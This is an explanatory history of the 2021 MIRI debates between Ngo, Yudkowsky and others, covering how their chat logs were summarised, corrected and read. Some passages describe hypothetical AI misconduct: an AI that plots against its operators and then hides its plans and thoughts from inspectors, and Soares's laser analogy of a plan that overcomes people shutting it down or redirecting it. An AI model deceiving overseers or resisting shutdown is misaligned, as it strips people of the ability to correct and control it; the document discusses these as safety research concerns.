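The notes led to a slower exchange in the margins of Tallinn's document, with no moderator and no need for both men to be online at the same time. On 20 September Tallinn asked how an AI that openly plots against its operators would turn into one that hides its plans. Yudkowsky replied at length five days later. Tallinn found the reply useful but said it didn't address his question, and rephrased it. Yudkowsky then described five kinds of system, from one that only repeats what has worked before to one that conceals its thoughts from people inspecting them. On 27 September Tallinn restated the first four in terms of familiar types of program, and said he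 couldn't see how to code an example of the fifth. Yudkowsky answered that Tallinn was plausibly understanding it correctly, because he too found the fifth much harder to specify. The exchange took a week, but Tallinn restated the argument without being asked, and Yudkowsky responded to him directly.

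## Summarising a dialogue so that both sides accept it

Tallinn had only one question to settle with Yudkowsky, and summarising whole sessions was harder. Readers' later complaint that the series lacked good summaries is only partly true. Ngo summarised the first session on 8 September 2021 and the second on 10 September, Soares restated one of Yudkowsky's arguments on 12 September, and Shah drafted a summary for his newsletter on 6 November.

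But the summaries in the series didn't give readers a short introduction. MIRI printed Ngo's and Soares's documents inside the first log, after the sessions they describe, with comments between the paragraphs. Without the comments, Ngo's second summary runs to more than a thousand words, and Soares's document is more than twice as long. In *Practically a Book Review*, a blog post about the Ngo–Yudkowsky debate, Astral Codex Ten's writer said he was trying to "trudge through" the dialogues and warned that the transcript was very long. Some readers still wanted a full digest, and Bensinger answered their request.

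### Yudkowsky's edits to Ngo's summaries

Ngo wrote his summaries as short speeches, with labels such as "Eliezer, summarized by Richard". When Ngo planned to tell a few people about the 8 September session, Soares thought it best to mark a summary as a summary and not imply that Yudkowsky endorsed it. Yudkowsky broadly agreed, though he was a bit worried that the summariser might be biased.

Ngo wrote the summaries of both men's positions. On 5 September he had asked Yudkowsky to summarise Ngo's position, but Yudkowsky wasn't sure he could do it without producing a straw man. On 14 September Soares suggested that each man paraphrase the other. Yudkowsky said he would have more trouble than usual, because he found "epistemic helplessness" painful to type out, and Ngo was happy to move to the next topic. As a result, Yudkowsky made nearly all the corrections in these documents, and they were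 to Ngo's account of him.

Ngo and Yudkowsky went through three versions of one clause in the first summary. Ngo first wrote that Yudkowsky thought our alignment techniques "will not be good enough" for a safe pivotal act. Yudkowsky objected that this meant giving up. Ngo changed it to say that the techniques will be very far from adequate, and Yudkowsky objected again, because "will" still meant failure whatever people did. He was claiming that humanity was well over an order of magnitude away from surviving if people carried on roughly as they were. On 10 September Ngo asked whether adding "on our current trajectory" would fix the problem, and Yudkowsky answered "Yes."

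Ngo's second summary opened by saying that "the core concept" people have trouble grasping is consequentialism. Yudkowsky asked for "a concept, which some people have had trouble grasping". This wording avoids ranking consequentialism first among his ideas and says only that some people get stuck there. He explained that the list of such concepts seemed endless, and that he hadn't talked much about this one until people started arguing about it. Ngo changed "the core concept" to "a core concept", dropping the claim that it was the only one but still calling it core.

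Another edit turned a prediction about the problem into a statement about the limits of Yudkowsky's knowledge. In Ngo's version, an AI's search for solutions is so general that "it'll be very hard to" confine it to a particular region. Yudkowsky asked for "I don't currently see how to" instead, which would not be proved wrong if someone found an easy method the next day. He also inserted "by default" before "so general", since people might manage to build something less general if they worked at it. He wrote that he always keeps in mind that he may be wrong about the difficulty, because that is one of the main places hope could come from.

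Some of Yudkowsky's corrections concerned content more than emphasis. Ngo had listed evolution, reinforcement learning and planning as three sources of consequentialism in living things. After Yudkowsky commented, Ngo described evolution as the ultimate source and the other two as its products.

When Ngo and Yudkowsky met again on 14 September, Yudkowsky gave one reason he asked for so many changes to phrases like "will happen". In 2008 he had argued that an AI could become enormously capable by repeatedly improving itself, but AI then advanced a long way through more computing power instead. Ngo said the old argument had assumed, without stating it, that nothing else would make it much less relevant. Yudkowsky agreed and said he had learned to state such assumptions explicitly.

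His own wording in the chats was often less careful. On 5 September he wrote "I think we all die", with no mention of a current trajectory. On 14 September he wrote that he expected AGI to kill everyone before self-driving cars are commercialised. Two months later he added a note that he had worded this incautiously and suggested replacing "expect" with "would not be the least bit surprised if", so a faithful summary of the original message would have overstated his view.

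But Ngo also dropped a qualifier on his own. In the chat on 8 September, he understood Yudkowsky to be saying that "almost no training regimes" produce an AI that thinks mostly about its assigned problem and very little about manipulating people. In the summary, he wrote "no training regime". Yudkowsky objected that he meant only the methods people will come up with first.

### Two uncharitable explanations and Ngo's reply

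In one comment on the second summary, Yudkowsky moved from Ngo's wording to his possible motives. Ngo had called the "outcome pump", an imaginary device that selects futures in which a certain outcome occurs, a particularly helpful thought experiment. Yudkowsky suggested calling it an "attempted" explanation because he thought most readers hadn't understood it. He was puzzled that Ngo so often presented whatever Yudkowsky had "happened to say a sentence about" as the key thing. He connected this with a wider failure in effective altruism to describe MIRI's views in a way MIRI would recognise.

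He then gave two explanations, which he called uncharitable and "a bit blunt and impolite". The first was that the misreading makes MIRI look odd, because listeners who don't find a concept impressive will think less of MIRI if they hear it is obsessed with that concept. The second was that the misreading flatters the person summarising. If Yudkowsky overrates a pet idea, his critics need only politely let him make his case. They don't have to consider that they may be the ones stuck on a side issue that he is explaining only because they asked.

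Yudkowsky admitted that his own account could also be self-flattering, since it is pleasant to believe that the other person is the one who is stuck, and wrote that this doesn't make the belief right. Neither explanation comes with evidence about Ngo in particular, and Ngo had a simpler explanation.

Ngo replied on 12 September that he had emphasised the outcome pump because Yudkowsky had described a similar time-travel scenario as a key moment in his understanding of optimisation, and consequentialism because it "kept coming up" in the first debate, where they had called it "deep problem-solving patterns". He accepted that Yudkowsky stresses whatever his opponent doubts, and asked what role consequentialism played if it wasn't very central.

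This is the more convincing account of the misreading. How often a subject came up was a poor guide to Yudkowsky's priorities, because it depended partly on what Ngo doubted, but it's an obvious guide for a summariser deciding what to leave out. Two days later, Yudkowsky complained again, this time about self-improving AI, that Ngo was treating the point where somebody got stuck as "the one big ultra-central thing".

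### Soares rebuilds one argument

Soares's document of 12 September was narrower and more detailed. He began by observing that saving the world seems to take a long series of clever actions, since people could just get started if a few simple ones were enough. He then imagined a plan for gaining wealth and acclaim by founding a startup. Such a plan might fail, but one that succeeds almost every time must contain ways of dealing with whatever goes wrong, such as methods for spotting competitors and putting pressure on their weak points. These corrections keep the plan aimed at its target, which could be anything, so the danger lies in the plan itself, regardless of what wrote it.

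He added that the parts of such a plan have to work together. A plan that trades five oranges for two apples and then two apples for four oranges loses an orange for nothing. Soares extended Yudkowsky's comparison with a laser, in which all the photons point the same way. A laser that has to hit a small, distant target must refocus in fog and correct for mirrors. In this comparison, people who shut an AI down are scattering its beam, and people who try to change its aim are putting up mirrors. Both groups want a plan that overcomes every obstacle except their own interference.

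Soares asked Yudkowsky to say whether this was on track and Ngo to paraphrase it. Yudkowsky replied that evening, "GOOD ANALOGY," and added that it conveyed the point to him at least, but that he already knew why it was true. He could confirm that Soares had described his view correctly, but he was poorly placed to judge whether the description would teach it to anyone else. A paraphrase by Ngo would have tested that, but there isn't one among the comments on the document.

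Soares also tried to state Ngo's side. He guessed that Ngo might find the whole argument plausible and conclude that people should save the world without "lasers", since systems such as AlphaGo, GPT and AlphaFold had achieved so much without planning in this way. He drafted a statement for Ngo to accept or correct, in which Ngo puts nearly all his effort into aligning AIs that memorise huge numbers of shallow patterns, because he expects that to be largely sufficient. Soares wrote the opposite statement for himself. He suspected that Ngo wouldn't accept the draft unchanged, but he hoped to reduce the disagreement to something that short.

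Soares had also noticed that Yudkowsky kept "beeping" at the same places in Ngo's summaries. He suggested that Ngo write out two points word for word, if Ngo believed them. The first was that Yudkowsky doesn't think a safe AI is impossible to build, but does think that many safety properties don't come by default and may take too long to master. The second was that consequentialism isn't particularly central for Yudkowsky, who sees it as an obvious background fact that other people dispute.

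One possible compromise was for Yudkowsky to acknowledge that "you can't" is a reasonable short form of "you don't get it by default and we won't have time", and for Ngo to acknowledge that the difference matters a lot to someone who accepts the rest of the argument. This was sensible, because a summary that repeats every qualification soon gets long. Neither man took it up in the comments on the document.

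### Shah's draft and the request to readers

Shah writes the *Alignment Newsletter*, which summarises recent work on AI alignment. On 6 November he emailed a draft to Yudkowsky and Ngo to check that he wasn't misrepresenting them, and said that conversations are a lot harder to summarise accurately than blog posts or papers. He didn't say why, but the trouble with Ngo's summaries suggests some reasons. Someone writing a paper decides what to emphasise and revises the wording before anyone else sees it, whereas in a chat the other person's questions strongly influence the emphasis and the first wording goes on the record.

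The log shows that Shah sent his draft at 7:06 and that Yudkowsky wrote the request to readers that now opens the series at 8:32. Yudkowsky said that some stumbles in summarising the dialogue had prompted the request. He didn't name Shah, but the times suggest that he had the draft in mind. He expected many people to learn about the debate from summaries, and his earlier requests, further down in the text, hadn't worked.

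Yudkowsky asked people not to call anything in the dialogue his main idea, key point or primary argument, because he had fitted his answers to Ngo's questions. He listed five substitutions. For example, "Eliezer's main reply is" should become "Eliezer replied that", and "Eliezer's main scenario for this is" should become a statement that he "sketched a hypothetical" in a conversation in September 2021. He also wanted summarisers to report what they had observed him say and stop guessing at his state of mind, though he declined to call this the main reason for his request.

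At 9:56 Yudkowsky raised the same objection with Shah, who had introduced a four-step argument as Yudkowsky's "main argument". The argument was that a pivotal act is needed and requires consequentialist plans, that training AIs to do impressive things will eventually produce systems that make such plans, that this training won't determine what the plans aim at, and that none of the proposed remedies seems to work. Yudkowsky said it would be fine to call it "his argument in the dialogue with Richard Ngo".

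Shah accepted the change on 8 November but still wanted to tell readers what the argument was for. He suggested several possibilities:

- It was one of several fairly independent arguments, and Yudkowsky would be almost as pessimistic without it.
- It was his main argument with an emphasis chosen for Ngo, and a refutation of its core would make a big difference to him.
- He hardly thought about it, and it had somehow become the topic.
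- The truth lay between these, or was something else entirely.

Shah asked Yudkowsky what the main argument was, if there was one. If Yudkowsky couldn't say, Shah would just write "his argument in this particular dialogue". Ngo had asked a narrower form of the same question eight weeks earlier.

### Whether a reader needs to know which argument matters most

Shah had a good reason to ask, because a reader who finds a flaw in the argument about consequentialism needs to know how much it weakens the case for pessimism. The flaw matters very little if Yudkowsky has several independent arguments, but it removes much of the case if the others depend on this one. Yudkowsky's preferred wording, "Eliezer replied that", is accurate but leaves the reader unable to tell which is true.

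Yudkowsky could answer that he has no main argument. On 8 September, before anyone had summarised that session, he told Ngo that he has just one view of intelligence, and that what he argues about depends on which points people resist. He said he would have been explaining different things if Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, had been running effective altruism.

That explains what Yudkowsky talks about, but not what his conclusion depends on. He can find consequentialism obvious, rarely think about it and still need it for his conclusion. Two of the four steps in Shah's summary use it, and without them the summary gives no reason to expect a catastrophe. Shah's list also blurs this distinction, because the first two possibilities are about how much depends on the argument and the third is about how much attention Yudkowsky pays to it.

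A dialogue tailored to one opponent can reveal some of a speaker's priorities when he says what would change his mind. Yudkowsky did this when he expressed interest in a pivotal act that needed only theorem-proving. On 8 September he also said that a potential crux was whether designing nanotechnology is a different kind of problem from predicting how proteins fold. If it isn't, he said, people could perhaps design nanotechnology safely with a successor to AlphaFold 2, an AI that predicts protein structures. A summariser can report both remarks without guessing at his state of mind, and they are a better guide to his priorities than how often a subject came up.

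They don't show how all Yudkowsky's arguments fit together, though. To find that out, someone has to ask him directly, as Shah did, or he has to set out his case without an opponent, as Ngo did for his own views on 25 September. Yudkowsky knew that letting opponents choose the subject could be a problem. He told Ngo that he may have missed something in 2008 because he was answering Hanson's objections when he should have been imagining how he could be wrong in either direction. Shah's question was therefore reasonable, and the published emails contain no answer from Yudkowsky.

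### From the draft to the published summary

Shah and Yudkowsky went through the draft of Shah's summary almost line by line, and Ngo corrected the parts about himself. Shah (2022) adopted most of their changes in the published version, which came out as a podcast on 23 January. When MIRI released the emails, it noted that Shah had since revised and published the summary.

| Draft of 6 November 2021 | Published version | Who objected |
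|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's "main argument" | His "argument in this dialogue" | Yudkowsky |
| Expect catastrophe unless we find a way to constrain what plans aim at | Expect catastrophe "by default" | Yudkowsky |
| "Narrow" AI might save the world | AI without "world-destroying intelligence and agency" might save it | Ngo |
| Narrow AI can't destroy the world, because people won't carry out plans that would | Removed | Ngo |
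| It is "plausible", but unlikely, that narrow AI could do alignment research better than people | AI that helps enough to matter is almost certainly already dangerous | Yudkowsky |
| An AI that only states plans might be a small improvement | Removed | Yudkowsky |

Even a careful reader can misread a dialogue, as Shah did with the word "plausible". He explained that he took it from the log, where Yudkowsky had mentioned one of "the more plausible advance-specified miracles". But Yudkowsky was talking about an AI that designs nanotechnology and never learns enough to notice people. Shah had applied the remark to AI that does alignment research, which Yudkowsky considered an extreme case of expecting an AI weak enough to be safe to do something very powerful. Ngo then had to ask whether "not plausible" meant that his argument was wrong or that Shah had misreported it. Yudkowsky meant that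 the argument was wrong, and said he wouldn't have presumed to judge the summary on Ngo's behalf.

At least one issue remained. Yudkowsky had said that constraining the goals of plans was not how he would divide up the problem. Shah asked whether he should also change an earlier sentence, which said that training doesn't constrain those goals, and what to replace it with. The published version still contains that sentence.

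Shah summarised the first log in about 550 words, and both debaters corrected a draft. He kept his own opinion in a separate section, and said in the AMA on MIRI's series that he more often tries to represent the whole discussion when he writes for the newsletter. He also linked to other people's summaries, "though with different emphases". He doesn't claim in the newsletter that either man approved the final text, so his summary falls short of the agreed one that Karnofsky and Soares later wrote of their own debate.

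In the same issue, Shah summarised the first discussion between Yudkowsky and Christiano. The two seemed to him to be "mostly talking past each other", so he left out the parts where they tried to address each other's views. Instead, he listed five ideas behind the expectation of sudden progress in AI and four behind the expectation of smooth progress. This meant he didn't have to decide which idea was anyone's main one, but it also obscured what the two disagreed about. Shah found all nine ideas compatible and wasn't sure that either man would strongly reject any of them. He presumed that they disagreed about other claims that neither had yet made explicit.

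## Publishing the raw logs and finding readers for them

Shah's January newsletter covered two of the discussions, and MIRI went on publishing logs until the end of February. At the AMA in March 2022, a reader reported that the series had 198,846 words by LessWrong's count, and compared it to a decent-sized novel. Reading that much silently at an ordinary 250 words a minute takes a little over 13 hours, and listening at 150 words a minute takes about 22. The reader asked whether anyone was considering "investing heavily in summarizing the content" so that people could get involved without reading it all.

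Bensinger replied that he didn't plan to summarise the discussions beyond the "extremely cursory job" he had already done on MIRI's index page, but he was very keen for other people to try. He preferred in-depth summaries of part of the series to a shallow summary of all of it. He also wanted the writers to give their own views, including their objections and how much they had changed their minds. He added that all the options seemed good to him.

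Personal responses, in which people report what they took from the debate, would suit someone who had read the logs and wanted to work out what they thought. They were less useful to the reader who had asked, since a newcomer needs a shallow overview to decide whether to spend 13 hours on the rest. But Yudkowsky had corrected many of Ngo's phrases, and personal responses had the advantage of making fewer claims about what either debater considered central.

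MIRI's index page summarizes each post in one to three points. The points for the first log give Yudkowsky's argument about consequentialism and quote Soares's comparison with a laser, but they leave out Ngo's reasons for disagreeing. The page is useful for choosing a log, but someone who reads only the page won't learn what both sides think.

One reader had already written the kind of response Bensinger wanted, a post on consequentialism and corrigibility, shortly after the first discussion and partly in reply to it. At the AMA, he asked whether his approach was "fundamentally doomed" or merely depended on hard problems that someone might solve. Another reader answered that the newer dialogues had left them less sure what corrigibility was, and asked what behaviour he expected from a corrigible AI.

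### What readers did with the full text

The reader who asked for a summary also admired the series' transparency, and found it "really nice to see discussions that normally happen in private" take place where everyone could reflect on them and give feedback. When the first log appeared in November 2021, another reader called it some of the more interesting and potentially impactful material on alignment in a long while.

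LessWrong's staff also curated the first log, marking it as especially worth reading. The curation notice praised the discussion of how intelligence works and the effort to explain ideas across a large gap in background. Its writer thought "good things would happen if we had more dialogs like this" and wanted to make them easier to hold and publish on the site. LessWrong later added a dialogue feature.

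Readers gave feedback on details that a summary might have left out. For example, a commenter named John disagreed with Ngo's point about the "genetic bottleneck", which is how little knowledge genes pass on. He thought this worth saying because both debaters had treated the claim as basically true. He wrote that most of the human genome is junk, so its size can't be what limits the information it carries. Someone replied that natural selection has to keep removing harmful mutations from useful genes but not from junk, and that this burden could be the limit. John answered that the burden for each gene doesn't rise with the number of genes, so it isn't a bottleneck.

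Ngo joined the thread and made his claim clearer than it had been in the log. He said that the commenters were discussing different relevant things, and that by "bottleneck" he meant a combination of the difficulty of getting knowledge from parents' brains into genes, the difficulty of getting it out again into children's brains, and the burden of a large genome. He agreed that John was probably right about the last of these. He also said he would be wrong if genes carry little knowledge mainly because more wouldn't be very useful.

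In another thread, a commenter helped a reader with an argument he hadn't understood from the log. The reader could see why somebody would eventually run a dangerous AI carelessly, but not why there was no easy way to run one safely, and wrote that "the argument for that point still isn't reaching me somehow". The commenter answered that an AI limited to narrow, well-defined requests probably can't perform a pivotal act, while one powerful enough to perform it has to deal with the complicated details of what people want.

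The reader then asked why alignment should be harder to learn than competence. He argued that if developers reward competent answers while they can still understand them, the AI stays competent later, so the same should hold for aligned answers. The commenter replied that almost any complex, long-term reward teaches competence, but very few teach alignment. The reader concluded that imperfect rewards would produce something like alignment only while the AI was weaker than its teachers. He compared this with people who gain power and stop following society's values, and wrote that he was "updating toward your view".

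He changed his mind because a commenter answered his particular objection, which neither the log nor a general digest could have done. But most readers of a long log won't have a commenter who understands Yudkowsky's position well and is willing to spend time answering them.

### Where readers lost patience

Another reader of the first log was annoyed that Yudkowsky didn't answer Ngo's yes-or-no questions with a yes or a no. He went through several of Ngo's attempts to restate Yudkowsky's argument and complained that Yudkowsky didn't agree with, disagree with or correct any of them. He wanted Yudkowsky to define "pivotal act" and to link to background material for less expert readers. He was puzzled that such a prolific writer could be bad at explaining his own field.

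A commenter defended Yudkowsky, arguing that one of Ngo's questions was ambiguous and that Yudkowsky's reply amounted to "Yes, in the following sense". The reader answered that he had only wanted Yudkowsky to indicate which way he was leaning before explaining, not to give one-word replies.

The reader also complained that when Ngo suggested going into the details, Yudkowsky didn't try to explain them, "at least not at first". He admitted that he "can't be bothered to read to the end". Further down the same post, Yudkowsky tried to explain them at length on 8 September, and Soares restated the argument on 12 September. MIRI could have addressed part of the complaint by adding a few definitions and a short guide at the top, without changing the log.

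One commenter, in notes he described as mostly for himself, thought Yudkowsky was "basically right but doing a poor job of arguing for the position" and found Ngo very patient and understanding. Someone joked in reply that Ngo was too patient and should blink twice if he was being held against his will.

The notes include an example of the poor arguing. Ngo had suggested that minds might naturally follow rules instead of pursuing outcomes, and Yudkowsky retorted that bureaucracies would then be a lot more efficient. The commenter argued the opposite, that bureaucracies would work better if people naturally pursued outcomes, because staff would treat the rules as helpful guidelines. He said he still agreed with Yudkowsky's overall position.

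He praised one paragraph of the log as a concise and reasonably accurate description of an important part of the problem. The paragraph concludes Soares's comparison with a laser, which MIRI also quotes on its index page. Soares wrote it between sessions, so this reader and MIRI both chose considered prose over live chat.

### The later LessWrong reviews

A reviewer on LessWrong returned to the first log around early 2023, a date estimated from their remark that they had helped edit an early version 18 to 20 months before. They thought the post "might be the best one of all the MIRI dialogues" but felt confused about how to relate to the series as a whole.

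The reviewer agreed with Yudkowsky and Soares and found much of what they wrote important and obvious, but found it hard to see what to do about it, since "the nature of the argument is kind of closed off". If the argument is correct, much of what people call alignment research no longer looks useful, and nobody has an obvious next step. The reviewer added that many people's jobs and funding depend on the argument being wrong, which makes it hard for the field to take it seriously.

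The reviewer had spent the previous two years investing in that field and now considered it one of the biggest mistakes of their life. They thought they would have avoided it if they had engaged more closely with the dialogues, or if there had been more discussion of them. They also suggested that the dialogues could have been more accessible, or could have started from Yudkowsky's conclusions and focused on "what's next" instead of answering one proposed solution after another. They most wanted to read Yudkowsky arguing with Soares or the researcher John Wentworth about what to do.

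When someone pointed out that the post hadn't existed two years earlier, the reviewer agreed that many of their plans were already under way when it came out. Even so, they had seen the text before almost anyone else, and that wasn't enough to make them reconsider. The review doesn't show whether the logs could persuade a sceptic, because the reviewer already found the arguments compelling.

The same person also reviewed what appears to be the post of the 14 September session. They valued its ways of thinking about consequentialism in AI, especially Yudkowsky's point that most correct theories unify predictions people had already made for shallower reasons, rather than making amazing new ones. Earlier explanations of similar ideas hadn't worked as well for them.

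### Audio versions

The Nonlinear Library, a podcast that converts forum posts to synthetic speech, released all the Ngo and Christiano conversations as audio. Someone from the project found them easy to follow, but other people wanted a different voice for each speaker and offered a bounty of about $230. The person from the project estimated that the work would take one to four tedious hours, but didn't have time to find and manage someone to do it.

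In September 2025 Peter Barnett released AI-generated podcasts of the series Bensinger had edited. He called them a personal project, and explained that he likes listening to audio and "there weren't good audio versions of the conversations". He also reminded listeners that the conversations were from 2021. People can listen to the series while doing something else, but the audio is no shorter than the text and is harder to skip through.

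### Issa Rice's table

Issa Rice started a wiki table of the MIRI conversations with columns for a summary, personal thoughts and further reading. Rice filled in two of its three rows in detail and left the one for "Takeoff Speeds" blank, which is close to the deep but partial response Bensinger had hoped for.

Rice's summary divides the 14 September session into five topics and gives each man's view on most of them. One topic is whether AI will cause years of rapid economic growth before it becomes dangerous. Yudkowsky thought this unlikely, though he knew of no single principle that rules it out. Rice couldn't find a clear opinion from Ngo, but guessed that much of Ngo's hope depended on such growth. The summary doesn't preserve the order of the messages or most of their wording.

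Rice found the session "frustrating to read" because the two men spent too long on how one ought to reason, and because Ngo rarely said what he believed, which made it hard to see where his questions came from. Rice liked Soares's moderation but wished he had been firmer. The LessWrong reviewer enjoyed the discussions of reasoning that Rice wanted less of.

Rice also disliked Ngo's document of 25 September. Rice had expected an explicit case for optimism but found "a meandering sequence of points", and had to reread it several times to reconstruct the argument. In this reconstruction, AGI is hard to build, which leaves more time. Meanwhile, narrower AIs misbehave in ways that alarm governments, and the United States and China stop everyone else from working on advanced AI. Rice says this argument is only implicit and wasn't sure of having fully understood it. The table contains no reply from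 Ngo.

### Scott Alexander's essays

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, published three essays on these debates in 2022. The January essay, on Ngo and Yudkowsky, focuses on whether people could use "tool" AIs that answer questions without acting as agents. It opens with a short history of AI safety, which gives newcomers a starting point that the log lacks. The second essay is about Yudkowsky's dialogue on biological anchors. MIRI linked to it in its 1 March newsletter as Alexander's "take" and didn't comment on its accuracy.

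The third essay, *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, which Alexander published on 4 April 2022, discusses the format the most. Since the real story was scattered over several blog posts and chat logs, he told it "as if it all happened at once". He quoted both men at length without preserving the order in which they wrote. In the part about self-improving AI, he quoted a 2013 paper by Yudkowsky, had Christiano "answer" it with a passage from his 2018 essay, and then gave the retort that Yudkowsky typed while reading that essay in September 2021. This is much easier to follow than the logs, but it makes three pieces written over eight years look like one conversation.

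Alexander also added much of his own material. To explain why Christiano thinks human evolution is a poor guide to AI, he imagines a company that forgot to set up a sales department. Its sales soar when it opens one, but a company that cared about profit would not have missed such an easy gain. Elsewhere he guesses what each man would say next, and labels these passages as guesses. He admits that he is missing one of Yudkowsky's arguments, about why steady improvement in an AI's design could still lead to a sudden jump in its abilities.

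He gives the live debate only a few paragraphs near the end and calls it "kind of disappointing". Christiano and Yudkowsky spent most of it trying to work out where they disagreed, and he thought they were on their best behaviour, "by which I mean boring". Most of his essay draws on material that Christiano or Yudkowsky had written alone.

Alexander declared the winner to be "Paul absolutely, Eliezer directionally". Forecasters on Metaculus gave a 69% chance that Christiano's version of a gradual takeoff would prove right, about four percentage points lower than before the debate. Alexander also cited a survey by Rafael Harth, in which the median moved from 5 to 7 on a scale from 1 (strongly for Christiano) to 9 (strongly for Yudkowsky). He called the two results similar, but the survey median ended on Yudkowsky's side while the Metaculus forecast still favoured Christiano. Both suggest that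 some readers moved towards Yudkowsky, though neither separates people who read the logs from people who read about them.

At least one participant corrected the essay. Alexander had presented Christiano as the successor to Hanson, who expected AI to arrive gradually. After talking to Christiano, he added that this was only relatively true, because Christiano still saw about a one-in-three chance of a fast takeoff. Christiano had already put the chance at about 30% in his 2018 essay, but it is easy to leave out when describing the debate as one between two opposing camps.

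### A digest of one conversation

Alexander's essay also led a reader to write a similar digest of the conversation on technology forecasting, as an entry in a competition at UC Berkeley. The reader had first heard of the debates from the essay and found it "incredibly clear and informative", but thought the logs were hard to decipher, partly because they were unfiltered and partly because the speakers tended to talk past each other.

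The digest groups the conversation under technological history, start-ups and differences between people, a division the writer called "at least a little artificial". It also cites outside evidence, including a study in which the research group AI Impacts searched 38 historical trends for sudden jumps and found ten large, well-supported ones. A commenter found the digest much more digestible than the originals.

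Yudkowsky thought Christiano's 2018 essay assumed a world without "secrets", the investor Peter Thiel's word for important truths that few people know and that give their discoverers an edge. The writer said it was hard to be sure how well this described Christiano, who had told the others that he hadn't read much of Thiel and had only a "vibe" of what the word meant.

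## Judging whether the two sides understood each other better

If a careful reader of the logs couldn't tell how well Yudkowsky had described Christiano, the participants may not have been sure either. Ngo, Christiano, Soares and Yudkowsky commented on how well the two sides had understood each other, some during the talks and some afterwards.

The comments from participants and readers don't all concern the same result. A debate can bring people to agree, give each an accurate picture of the other's view, or identify a crux that both recognise, and it can do one of these without the others. People sometimes agree because one has misread the other, and two people who understand each other perfectly may still not know what evidence would resolve their disagreement.

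### What Ngo changed his mind about

Ngo reported his clearest change of view at the end of his document of 25 September 2021. He now thought AI risk was higher than he had previously believed, but he had found Yudkowsky's arguments about consequentialism less convincing than he expected. His view changed because, after listing measures that might reduce the risk, he concluded that each would require too much competent effort from governments to justify the optimism he had started the debate with.

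Ngo therefore moved towards Yudkowsky's conclusion on a subject they had barely discussed, while the argument they had spent so long on disappointed him. The debate contributed to this shift by leading him to write the document, but he mostly persuaded himself.

When Ngo and Yudkowsky met for the last time, on 4 October, they got closer to agreement by discussing a specific task. Yudkowsky doubted that an AI limited to shallow pattern-matching could invent nanotechnology. Ngo compared the task with building cars, which have thousands of parts but, he thought, didn't depend much on deep principles at first. Yudkowsky answered that steam engines hadn't worked until engineers had the mathematics of heat, and that AlphaFold can't invent new concepts. Ngo found this "fairly persuasive", though he still expected people to find cleverer and cleverer uses for narrow systems. (The historical claim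 is doubtful, since Thomas Newcomen's steam engines were pumping water out of mines decades before that mathematics existed.)

Thinking about nanotechnology made Ngo more sympathetic to the idea that general intelligence will bring a sudden jump in what AI can do. It also made him expect AGI later, which would leave more time to do useful things with narrow AI. He wasn't sure how much of the effect came from a vague intuition that "intelligence is magic". The two men also discovered that they both expected mathematics to need shallower thinking than science, and Ngo said they weren't finding strong disagreements there.

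### Whether each man could describe the other's view

On 8 September, Ngo said he had a better outline of Yudkowsky's view but lacked the details. He made a similar assessment in the comments on the published log of 14 September, most likely in November. He wrote that he had a reasonable outline of consequentialism and could produce an analogy about as good as Soares's laser, but still didn't know why Yudkowsky found the idea so much more compelling than he did. He suggested that Yudkowsky might understand its details and implications better, or that the two might have different intuitions about abstractions.

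The later sessions had evidently not added much to the outline, as Ngo himself had suspected on 4 October.

In the 4 October session, Ngo tried applying his picture of Yudkowsky to a new case. He imagined Yudkowsky in the 1930s hearing what would happen with nuclear weapons over the next 80 years, and thought Yudkowsky would have called it "insanely optimistic". Ngo thought he would instead have predicted that people could build a bomb in their back yards 30 years after the first one, and that governments wouldn't be competent enough to stop them.

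Ngo's picture of Yudkowsky was partly right, but it overstated his general pessimism. Yudkowsky's answer to it was "Mmmmmmaybe." He agreed that nuclear weapons had turned out surprisingly well by the standards of earlier history, but said that his pessimism about AGI carries over to very few other subjects. He said he is more optimistic than the average person about global warming and almost every futuristic technology apart from AGI.

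Vaniver repeated the exercise in the AMA, guessing that a Yudkowsky living in the 1930s would have given nuclear weapons a 3–30% chance of turning out all right, and that the present-day Yudkowsky gives AGI a 0.03–3% chance. Vaniver wanted to know from him whether an equally good outcome with AGI would be ten times as surprising as the one with nuclear weapons, or more like a thousand times. Vaniver, a sympathetic reader of the whole series, still had only a rough idea of how pessimistic Yudkowsky was.

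Yudkowsky had at least as much trouble describing Ngo. On 4 October he said he didn't understand Ngo's exact model, and the comments on the 14 September log show one thing he was missing. Ngo had asked which successful predictions Yudkowsky could credit to expected utility theory, the mathematical account of consistent choice that Yudkowsky connects with consequentialism. One commenter suspected that Ngo had no specific account of where the theory fails and didn't think he needed one.

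Ngo confirmed this. He thought that most attempts to unify very different phenomena are too vague even to be wrong. For example, he wouldn't know where to start in explaining how fluid dynamics is wrong about the economy, even though money does "flow". He admitted that the comparison was exaggerated, since he considered consequentialism an important idea. But he wanted Yudkowsky to show that it was more than a suggestive metaphor, and he thought advance predictions were one of the best ways to do that.

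Yudkowsky then suggested a different explanation for Ngo's question, which was that Ngo had been raised to believe that every powerful theory should make bold predictions, as Newton's theory of gravity did about Neptune. Yudkowsky thought expected utility was more like calculus. In his view, it would be confused to demand that Newton prove the worth of calculus by producing a valuable object with it, and sensible to ask whether the planets move as his equations describe.

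This is a reasonable point about mathematics, but it didn't answer Ngo, who had just said he wanted to know whether the concept was clear enough to predict anything. Ngo replied that Yudkowsky still overestimated his deference, and asked him to assume "I'm at least making a more interesting error than that". He cared less about the rules of good science than about having a way to tell a precise idea from a loose one.

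### Ngo's advice to inhabit the view

Ngo came to think that he and Yudkowsky differed in how they treat abstractions. The difference had appeared at the start of the 14 September session, when they discussed Yudkowsky's old argument about self-improving AI. Ngo thought that powerful abstractions get messier in the real world, which predictably makes them less applicable.

Yudkowsky denied that the abstraction was to blame for AI advancing by another route first. He compared this to a company that plans how to serve a million users but fails because it can't hire enough programmers to build the app. The plan may have been fine, but the company never got far enough to use it.

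Ngo thought the distinction was mainly semantic, but it affects how much to trust the argument about consequentialism. On Ngo's account, people should discount any such argument somewhat, even if they can't say where it goes wrong, whereas on Yudkowsky's they need to name something specific that will happen first.

Vaniver opened a thread in the AMA by quoting Ngo's most considered verdict on the debate. Ngo wrote that Yudkowsky's core intuitions about intelligence weren't too implausible, but weren't compelling enough to support everything Yudkowsky based on them. Ngo thought that his and Yudkowsky's different attitudes to abstraction had limited the discussion, as similar differences had in Yudkowsky's earlier debate with Hanson, and that more debate would probably run into the same problem. He thought it would be more productive to try to inhabit Yudkowsky's perspective "deeply enough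 to rederive his conclusions". This might produce new explanations, which might lead to clearer cruxes.

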